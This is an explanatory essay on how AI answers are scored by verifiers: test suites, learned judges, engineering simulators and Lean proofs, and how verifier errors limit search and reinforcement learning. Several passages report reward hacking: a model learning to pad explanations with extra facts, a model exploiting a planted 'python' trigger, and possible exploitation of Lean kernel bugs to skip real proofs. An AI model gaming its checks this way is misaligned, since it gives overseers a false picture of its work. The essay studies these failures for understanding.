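# Making hard problems checkable with test suites, learned verifiers and engineering simulators

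## How a hard problem is given a score

A verifier is any procedure that scores a proposed answer to a problem. It can be a short program, a trained model, a physics simulation or a human grader. Verifiers matter in artificial intelligence because a system that can score its own attempts automatically can make many of them, keep the good ones and learn from them. Much of mathematics and programming comes with a nearly ready-made automatic check, and language models have improved especially fast in those fields. In most other fields, somebody has to build the check first, and it usually has errors.

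### Checking an answer and finding one

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a program can check a completed grid in seconds by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described the question as still open in late November 2026. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

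Software can also be much quicker to check than to write. Writing a program that schedules hospital shifts may take weeks, while running it on a few hundred test cases and comparing the results with the expected output takes seconds. Unlike a Sudoku check, which covers every rule of the puzzle, the tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down. A check on a bridge design is even less conclusive. An engineer chooses among countless shapes, materials and thicknesses, and structural software can then compute whether the chosen design carries its load, but the software models an idealised bridge, without the particular soil and welds of the real one.

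The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. Wei's post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* also gives examples of tasks where checking is no easier than solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and a new diet that anyone can propose in a sentence would take years to evaluate. Wei points out that people can widen the gap by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a coding exercise. Generated tests, learned verifiers and engineering simulators are all work of this kind.

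### Four possible outcomes

The target is what the user really wants, such as correct code or a bridge that stands. The proxy score is the number the verifier gives, which developers use in place of the target. For a verifier that simply accepts or rejects, the two can come apart in two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts; a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and 100 of them are right (the numbers are invented):

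| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (100) | 90 | 10 false negatives |
| Wrong answer (900) | 45 false positives | 855 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 90 out of 135, or two thirds. The verifier accepts only one wrong answer in twenty, but precision is still this low because so many of the attempts were wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts had been right, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 15%.

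Verifiers differ in whether they more often reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Rule-based checkers fail on differences in format. For example, if the answer key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a program that compares the two strings finds no match.

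### Searching with a score and training on it

A score can be used for search, which selects among a model's outputs without changing the model. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Evolutionary search runs in rounds. In each round, a model produces variations on the best candidates so far, the verifier scores the variations, and a program keeps the best for the next round. Google's AlphaEvolve works roughly this way. Wei's example of the kind of problem it handles is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A program can check that a proposed packing fits and measure the outer hexagon, so the search can continue as long as there is money for computing.

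The other use is training, where the score changes the model itself. The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, explains it through small examples, and Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to deploy it successfully. One round goes like this:

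1. The training program picks a problem with a checkable answer. In Lambert's example the problem is to add up the prime numbers below 20, and the key holds 77.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each ending with a final answer in an agreed format.
3. The verifier extracts each final answer and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, the verifier runs tests, and commonly gives 1 only if all of them pass.
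4. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, computes $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ (a tiny added constant prevents division by zero). If two of the eight attempts earn a 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.
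5. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights, making attempts with positive values more probable and those with negative values less so.
6. The updated model makes fresh attempts, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems.

The verifier in step 3 checks only the final answer, so an attempt with bad reasoning still gets full reward if it ends in 77. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

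### Why errors cost more in training

When best-of-n selects a false positive, the user gets one bad answer, but the model doesn't change. Heavy search can still do harm, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a learned score eventually worsens results on the true objective, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But best-of-n can only select errors the model already makes, while training makes those errors more frequent because step 5 treats an accepted wrong answer like a right one. The trained model then makes the same kind of error on other problems.

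When a verifier accepts wrong answers, training can make those errors more common, which increases their influence on later training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed an idealised version of the training process and found that accepted errors influence the model in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. That share can shrink if learning to favour right answers over rejected ones also favours them over the accepted errors. They also proved that nobody can tell from the training record whether any accepted answers are wrong, because every prompt, attempt and verdict would look the same either way. Finding out takes information from outside the verifier, often from a held-out check, which is a verifier that nobody used in training or search.

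Researchers can rarely observe a model exploiting a flawed verifier, because the true score is usually unknown. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, constructed a task where a program can compute it. A model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the program works out exactly which facts determined the decision. The researchers trained a small model for 150 steps against a flawed verifier, which checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. The verifier did not penalize extra facts, so the model learned to include them. One explanation late in training cited eight facts when only three determined the decision. The flawed verifier's score finished at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

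This model earned a high proxy score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. The size of the harm varied a good deal across ten repeat runs with other models and settings, but the flawed verifier did worse than the exact one in all ten, and clearly worse in seven.

Gupta and Joshi report that random verifier errors mostly slow learning down, because the model has no pattern to pick up. The dangerous false positives are those the model can learn to trigger. In one experiment from their survey, researchers planted a flaw that made the verifier accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this verifier got 0.6% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the flaw.

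### Three ways to make a check

A test suite checks a program by running it on chosen inputs. A reviewer who reads the code line by line can, with enough patience, also reason about inputs nobody has tried. Lambert's example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, with tests for the values at 0, 1 and 10. Those tests are quick and objective, but a function that returned the right number for those three inputs and nonsense for all others would pass them. Programmers have traditionally written tests by hand. Language models can now generate them in bulk, which makes it possible to test software that never had tests but leaves open who checks the tests themselves.

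Free-form answers in medicine or economics often can't be checked by running them or matching a single string, so an expert usually judges them. A learned verifier, a model trained or prompted to judge answers, takes the expert's place. It may give one overall score or work through a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a verifier with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to compare free-form answers with a reference answer. A model of the same size that learned from the verifier's scores outperformed one ten times larger by 8.6%. The reference answers came from experts, web users and other language models, so the method mainly extends the use of existing judgements rather than removing the need for judgement.

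A simulator estimates how a design would perform without building it. It solves the equations that govern the design, such as those for stress, airflow or heat, and returns numbers like the deflection of a beam under load. Engineering scores usually have two parts. The first is a set of hard constraints, which a design must meet before its performance counts. For example, a bridge that collapses gets no credit for its low cost. The second part ranks the designs that meet the constraints by performance. The simulator gap is the difference between a design's simulated performance and its performance when built. A search that tries millions of designs may well find the ones whose performance the simulator overstates most.

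### Formal proof, where the check is exact

Formal proof comes closest to a verifier without false positives. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians, and a small component called the kernel does the checking. Since the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks, a language model can propose a proof, read the error messages and revise until it passes. *Eureka* (2026) presents a service that works this way and proved 670 of the 672 problems in a benchmark drawn from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician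 working with Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, which nobody needs to read in full to trust the proof.

The kernel is itself software, and AI agents turned out to be good at finding bugs in it. The worry was that a model might exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless explicitly told to. Lean's creator responded with more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists four additional ones, including one that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency.

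The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but that statement may not be the one anybody wanted, and this problem is harder to engineer away. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed otherwise). Reading the statement is sometimes easy, but it can be a project in itself. The statement of the classification theorem for finite simple groups rests on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

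Lean can also express properties of programs, so the same issue arises in software. Although a proof cannot show that a specification describes what the customer needed, it can show that a program meets the specification for every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do in general.

### Goodhart's law and the dispute

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. Here, the Goodhart effect means that a proxy score tracks its target less well when someone optimises the score. The effect doesn't occur in Sudoku, because the score and the target are the same thing. In the access-control experiment, it appeared within 150 training steps.

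Most valuable work lies between those cases, and people disagree about how much of it can be made as easy to check as Sudoku. Wei thinks AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify (he lists five conditions for easy verification), which makes building new checks one of the most useful things anyone can do. A more pessimistic view is that the errors in an imperfect check limit how much real improvement it can support, and that past some point further optimisation mostly produces solutions that exploit those errors. A third view, drawn from practice, is that any fixed check has this limit, but people can raise it by auditing the check and repairing it as failures appear.

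Large computing budgets intensify the disagreement. A company that can afford a million attempts has far more chances to exploit any flaw in a verifier than a university lab that can afford a hundred attempts against the same one. People disagree about how long a rising score continues to indicate a better result as attempts increase, and about whether the extra money produces better designs and programs or only higher scores.

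## The view that most valuable work can be made checkable

AI systems have usually become good at a task once researchers could measure performance on it automatically. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei turned this pattern into a law, writing that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Optimists accept that most work is hard to check today but expect this to change, largely because AI can help build the checks.

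### Five conditions for an easy check

Suppose a company wants to replace an old payroll program (an invented example). An engineer runs the old program on 10,000 past payslips and saves the results, and every candidate replacement then has to reproduce them. This check does well on Wei's five conditions:

1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees what a good solution is, in this case the same pay as before.
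2. **Speed.** Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale.** Many checks can run at once, here on as many machines as the company cares to rent.
4. **Low noise.** The score follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible. The payroll check slips a little here, because it would penalise a replacement for fixing an old bug.
5. **A graded score.** The verifier can rank solutions. A program that gets 9,900 payslips right beats one that gets 9,000.

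The fifth condition is the easiest to work around. Most AI benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many problems gives a graded score. The conditions matter because a model improves through a very large number of small adjustments, and when they are met, each adjustment is quick and carries a lot of information. Wei thinks this is also why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

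Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with. Wei himself notes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. AI might have improved on hard-to-verify tasks too, without anyone measuring it.

The view also depends heavily on its fourth condition, that a score follows quality closely however hard anyone optimises it. Few people would dispute that AI can learn a task that has such a score, but they disagree about whether the checks people build for medicine or bridge design will meet this condition.

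### Why the set of checkable tasks might grow

The argument from Wei's law to most valuable work has four steps.

1. People can optimise whatever they can score. In Wei's terms, being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create a training environment. Some problems don't even require a skill that transfers. When AlphaEvolve searches for the best way to pack hexagons, "overfitting" to that one problem is harmless, because that one answer is all anybody wants.
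2. Effort spent beforehand makes a task easier to score. The saved payslips might take a week to prepare, but they can then mark a million attempts. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei's example is the request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players speeds up the check but doesn't settle every answer.
3. AI now does much of that effort. In August 2026 an OpenAI model found new results on ten research problems, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the same model then formalised each argument in Lean. Models also write software tests and grade free-form answers, and agents have begun to build engineering tasks together with their graders.
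4. The set of scoreable tasks therefore grows as AI improves. Better models build more checks, and those checks train better models.

Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) applies the same reasoning to everyday documents. He predicts that a report or blog post will come with a checklist showing that several language models have confirmed that it is factually accurate, logically consistent and readable, and that its central idea is new. Mathematicians and programmers already work somewhat like this, and Cunningham expects the practice to spread to all other knowledge work as models get better at judging correctness.

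The third step seems the most doubtful. It assumes that checking the work is easier than doing it, or at least easy enough to be worthwhile. This is clearly true of the payroll program, but it may not be true of a memo on whether a company should enter a new market. A model can look up the memo's figures, but deciding what would make its advice good takes much of the same judgement as writing it.

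### The October 2026 mathematics release

AI has made rapid progress in mathematics, where an exact check exists. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Training had begun only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

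The results were also cheap to produce. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

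OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and more than 3,600 of them produced nothing to publish. By Leech and colleagues' count, the company presents 63% of the other 372 as fully solved and reports special cases for another 27%. If the model had written a plausible but wrong paper on each of the 3,600, a verifier that accepted one wrong paper in twenty would have let through about 180. An exact check removes this problem for papers that have one.

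About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. For the rest, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Some did, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the error to an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics.

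None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence for formal checking. All three failed because of the same mistake, and a single mistake placed at random had a 55% chance of falling among the papers without code. The way Lean checks proofs is a better reason to trust the formal ones.

An exact check can save a lot of reading. For example, a 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before this paper, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those nine lines and rely on the computer's check of the proof instead of reading the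 199 pages.

Checking works less well in other cases. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, claims to prove the full conjecture, but Xena found that its Lean code proves only a corollary. Some checks also don't meet Wei's requirement that they take seconds. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

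The people who build Lean's libraries have mixed feelings about mass-producing formal mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the goal in their title and describe AI as remarkably good at proving theorems, with or without Lean. But they are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, which they think would probably do lasting damage if done badly. Mathematics has the most reliable verifier of any field, so if mass-produced checks worry experts there, they deserve at least as much suspicion elsewhere.

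### Amodei's doubt about tasks that are hard to verify

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is among the most optimistic people in the AI industry, but he is less certain about work that is hard to check. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest to "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that aren't verifiable, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a scientific discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

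A Mars plan does badly on nearly all of Wei's conditions. Good launch windows open about every 26 months, an attempt costs billions of dollars, and one safe landing reveals little about whether a different plan would have been better. Optimists can fairly reply that much of the plan can be split into checkable parts, such as the trajectory and fuel budget, which software can already test. But somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable and what to leave behind, and trajectory software can't score those decisions.

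Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested that the emphasis on verification shows a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalise, since people get good at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei disagreed, though he gave no figures: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." In the bad case he described, AI masters every verifiable task and many of the skills carry over, but not enough of them to cover everything else.

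Amodei is optimistic because he thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as earlier language models. Those models began to generalise well when training moved from GPT-1's narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, to GPT-2's broad sample of the internet. In reinforcement learning, laboratories are moving from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this account, a laboratory builds a training environment for spreadsheets to add variety, and doesn't need another for every office program.

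### How far skill carries over

The whole view holds only if generated checks are accurate and stay accurate while a model optimises against them. Skill gained on checkable tasks must also carry over to tasks for which nobody can build a check. Researchers have tested this carry-over directly, and it seems to weaken as tasks become less similar to the training tasks.

Training on some coding tasks transfers well to others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on only 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. On a benchmark of software projects lasting several hours, it went from completing 1 of 20 to 5 of 20. If 1,700 good checks can produce these gains, the view can hold without a check for every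 task, at least within programming.

Results are more mixed for transfer between different kinds of checkable problem. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that while mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other subjects, logic puzzles, simulation and table-reading, which models see less of in their original training text, mostly needed training of their own. Even in mathematics, code and science, the hardest benchmarks gained little from training on other subjects, which weakens the hope that transfer will produce expert-level work.

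*Gym-V* (2026), a study of training on visual puzzles and games, found that training on a broad set of tasks improved performance on other tasks, while narrow training could reduce it. Training on a game about crossing a frozen lake made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048, apparently because it had learned a default strategy that was wrong for that puzzle. This fits Amodei's analogy fairly well, since he also expects generalisation to come from broad training.

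*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most discouraging evidence. It compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.87% on average in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% in the others. One coding model gained 30% in its own field and lost 23% elsewhere. Because those models had trained on many kinds of data, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on either mathematics or code improved results in the other, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on those knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and code.

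Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the closest thing to a direct test of carry-over from checkable to uncheckable work. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. A rule-based program marked mathematics answers against a key. Alternatively, a reward model, which had learned from human preferences, scored the whole reply without seeing any key. The last two columns give the share of open-ended conversations in which a judge preferred the model's reply to a rival's:

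| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating written mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable mathematics improved a model's conversation about 70% as much as chat training did on Arena-Hard, and 45% as much on AlpacaEval 2. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored about the same, so more checkable data of this kind doesn't seem to close the gap with chat training.

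Imitating worked solutions barely improved conversational ability, so the transfer seems to come from reinforcement learning itself. Similarly, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a small model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems got better at ordinary mathematics benchmarks, and that the improvement came from the reinforcement stage rather than the imitation stage before it.

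The last row of the table also supports the optimists' view. The chat-trained model had no answer key during training, yet it nearly matched the mathematics-trained model at mathematics. A learned verifier may therefore be able to replace an exact one over a short training run. The conversation scores call for some caution because the judge was a language model whose preferences may overlap with the reward model's.

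These results suggest much better carry-over than those of Hu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues began with a raw model that had never learned to answer questions helpfully, so almost any reinforcement learning had a lot of room to improve it. Most of the models in the earlier comparison had already been through such training and had less to gain. All of these models except Kimi are also small. The leading laboratories train on far more varied tasks and publish little about how well their training carries over, so Amodei may be right about what Anthropic sees.

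Such experiments can also measure carry-over only to tasks that researchers have some way to score. The legal and medical benchmarks have answer keys, and the chat benchmarks have a judge, so even the tasks this research treats as "uncheckable" can already be graded. Nobody has measured whether training on mathematics improves a plan for a Mars mission, and nobody can until there is a way to tell good plans from bad ones. On the published evidence, carry-over is real but too inconsistent to rely on for work far from the training tasks. Progress on that work therefore depends mostly on building accurate checks field by field.

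## The view that imperfect checks limit what optimisation can achieve

Pessimists accept that people can build automatic checks for many more kinds of work, but object that nearly all of these checks will accept some wrong answers and that extra computing can't make up for this. A model may produce the right answer in one of its attempts without anyone being able to identify it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems at least once when it attempted each one thousands of times, but its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them.

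The best arguments for this view are mathematical. Each starts from assumptions about how a check goes wrong, and an optimist can reject some of them.

### A limit on precision

Suppose a model answers a certain problem correctly with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $s$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The chance that an attempt is right and passes is $ps$, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is $(1-p)f$. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is therefore

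$$\text{precision} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

A verifier that accepts every right answer ($s = 1$) and one wrong answer in twenty ($f = 0.05$) has a precision of about 95% if the model is right half the time, 69% if it is right one time in ten, and 17% if it is right one time in a hundred.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer any more likely to be right. Iyengar gives the exact chance that a user who takes a random accepted answer ends up with a right one after $n$ attempts:

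$$\text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-a)^n\right), \qquad a = ps + (1-p)f$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. With $p = 0.01$ and the verifier above, the user gets a right answer 8% of the time from 10 attempts, 17% of the time from 100, and still 17% of the time from a million. After 1,000 attempts the model has almost certainly written a right answer, but the verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every right one it accepts.

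Verifier errors matter most on hard problems. To bring precision back up to 95% at $p = 0.01$, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,900, instead of one in twenty. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for models that learn from their own accepted answers, showing that weaker models have a larger share of wrong answers among them. This weakens the case for solving hard problems by brute force, because people mostly want a large search when the model rarely succeeds.

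### When extra attempts do harm

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limit is a reason not to rely on repeated sampling. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with the tests supplied for each exercise as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests. Programs that passed the supplied tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. In many cases, even unlimited attempts by a weaker model would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

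The researchers then assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a penalty to an accepted wrong program. When computing was free and the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the penalty was large enough, the best number was zero, meaning that the user would do better not to ask the model.

A tenth attempt at an exercise is as likely to succeed as the first, but it can still do harm because exercises differ in difficulty, and those that reach a tenth attempt are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B: the model succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy exercises and 13% at hard ones, 58% of exercises are easy, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. These values imply that a program accepted on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being right. That chance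 falls to 58% if the first accepted program comes on the second attempt, and to 42% if it comes on the third. By then the exercise is almost certainly a hard one, so most programs accepted from further attempts are wrong.

The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, wrong programs that passed the tests accumulated more slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile, especially when bugs did little harm. The researchers could not explain this difference. The gap between weak and strong models also came largely from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises they counted, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. An optimist can reasonably reply that those 70 exercises need better tests.

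### Can a better check escape the limit?

The precision formula assumes that $f$ is above zero and stays the same as attempts accumulate, and that attempts at a given problem are independent. But $f$ depends on the model as well as the verifier. Iyengar finds that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's tests rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Better models therefore help less than the formula suggests with $f$ held fixed: raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase precision from 95% to 99.4% if $f$ stayed at 0.05, but only to about 97% if $f$ rose to 0.31. Stroebl and colleagues mostly report a different ratio, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve because strong models write few wrong programs.

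Adding checks can lower $f$, but the gain is limited because verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If two verifiers each accept one wrong answer in twenty and their mistakes are independent, they both accept only one in 400, and precision at $p = 0.01$ rises from 17% to 80%. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language-model judges on the MATH-500 competition problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered it by a quarter, and the user's chance of getting a right answer from 64 attempts rose by 4.8 percentage points. Someone therefore has to measure how far the verifiers' errors overlap before multiplying their error rates together.

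The other reply to the precision argument, and perhaps the best, is to make the check stricter, even if it then rejects most right answers. Suppose a strict verifier accepts only one right answer in ten but also only one wrong answer in 10,000 (again, invented numbers). At $p = 0.01$ its precision is 91%. The user needs about 900 attempts to get an accepted answer, compared with about 17 under the looser verifier, but a large computing budget can cover that. The approach works only if a stricter standard removes wrong answers faster than right ones. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of best-of-n is determined by the shape of the curve that plots $s$ against $f$ as the standard tightens.

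### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n with a graded score is the strictest standard, since only the top-scoring candidate gets through. Whether this helps depends on how much of the top score comes from quality and how much from scoring error. Let $V$ be a candidate's true quality and $X$ the error in scoring it, so that the proxy score is $U = V + X$. In the simplest case, $V$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

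Adding two such variables gives a score with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning candidate scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of any particular score:

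$$E[V \mid U] = U/2$$

The winner's true quality is therefore about 2.3, half its score, so the score is a badly inflated estimate of quality. But the winner is still far better than an average candidate, and a larger search would find a better one. With a million candidates, the top score is about 6.9 and the winner's true quality about 3.4. If scoring errors always followed this pattern, pessimists would be right to distrust the scores but would have no reason to object to optimising them.

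Now take a second scorer that is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000. For the remaining one, a bug adds a huge amount to the score, and the size of the addition varies widely from case to case. As soon as a search includes such a candidate, it wins, whatever its quality:

| Candidates | Normal errors: winning score | Normal errors: true quality | Rare huge errors: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
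| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

In a trial with 10 or 100 candidates, the buggy scorer looks better than the other one, so a developer who ran only a small trial would choose it. With 10,000 candidates it is useless, because the search returns a candidate of average quality with an enormous score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The buggy scorer is a simple example of heavy-tailed error. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. For example, if two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably very tall. If two strangers have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it, because wealth has a heavy tail and height doesn't. Similarly, when errors have a heavier tail than quality, an extreme score most likely comes from an ordinary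 candidate with an extreme error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for a search that keeps only candidates scoring above a threshold $t$. If quality and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

In the limit, the accepted candidates are no better than random ones. If the errors are instead light-tailed, as normal errors are, and quality has no upper bound, the expected quality of the accepted candidates grows without limit. Heavy search can therefore greatly improve quality with one verifier and fail to improve it with another, even when both have the same average error.

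The paper also shows that a common safeguard in training may fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, in the hope of keeping it where the score is reliable. With heavy-tailed errors, a model could behave as before almost all the time and very rarely give an answer with an extremely high score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high at almost no penalty, while its true quality stayed the same. This result doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality, but it shows only that such a model exists, and training might never find it.

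Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. In one test, they examined the scores that Starling 7B, the larger of the two, gave to 16,000 generated replies. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for text with extreme scores, but found only modest scores. This is encouraging for reward models of that size and age. But they think errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality, and they warn that later sources of reward could have heavy tails.

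An optimist can avoid the catastrophic case by capping the score. A pass/fail check already does this, since no answer can earn more than 1, but the precision limit then applies. Capping is less attractive when the developer wants the best possible value of something like fuel efficiency, because a cap might hide a real improvement as well as a simulator error.

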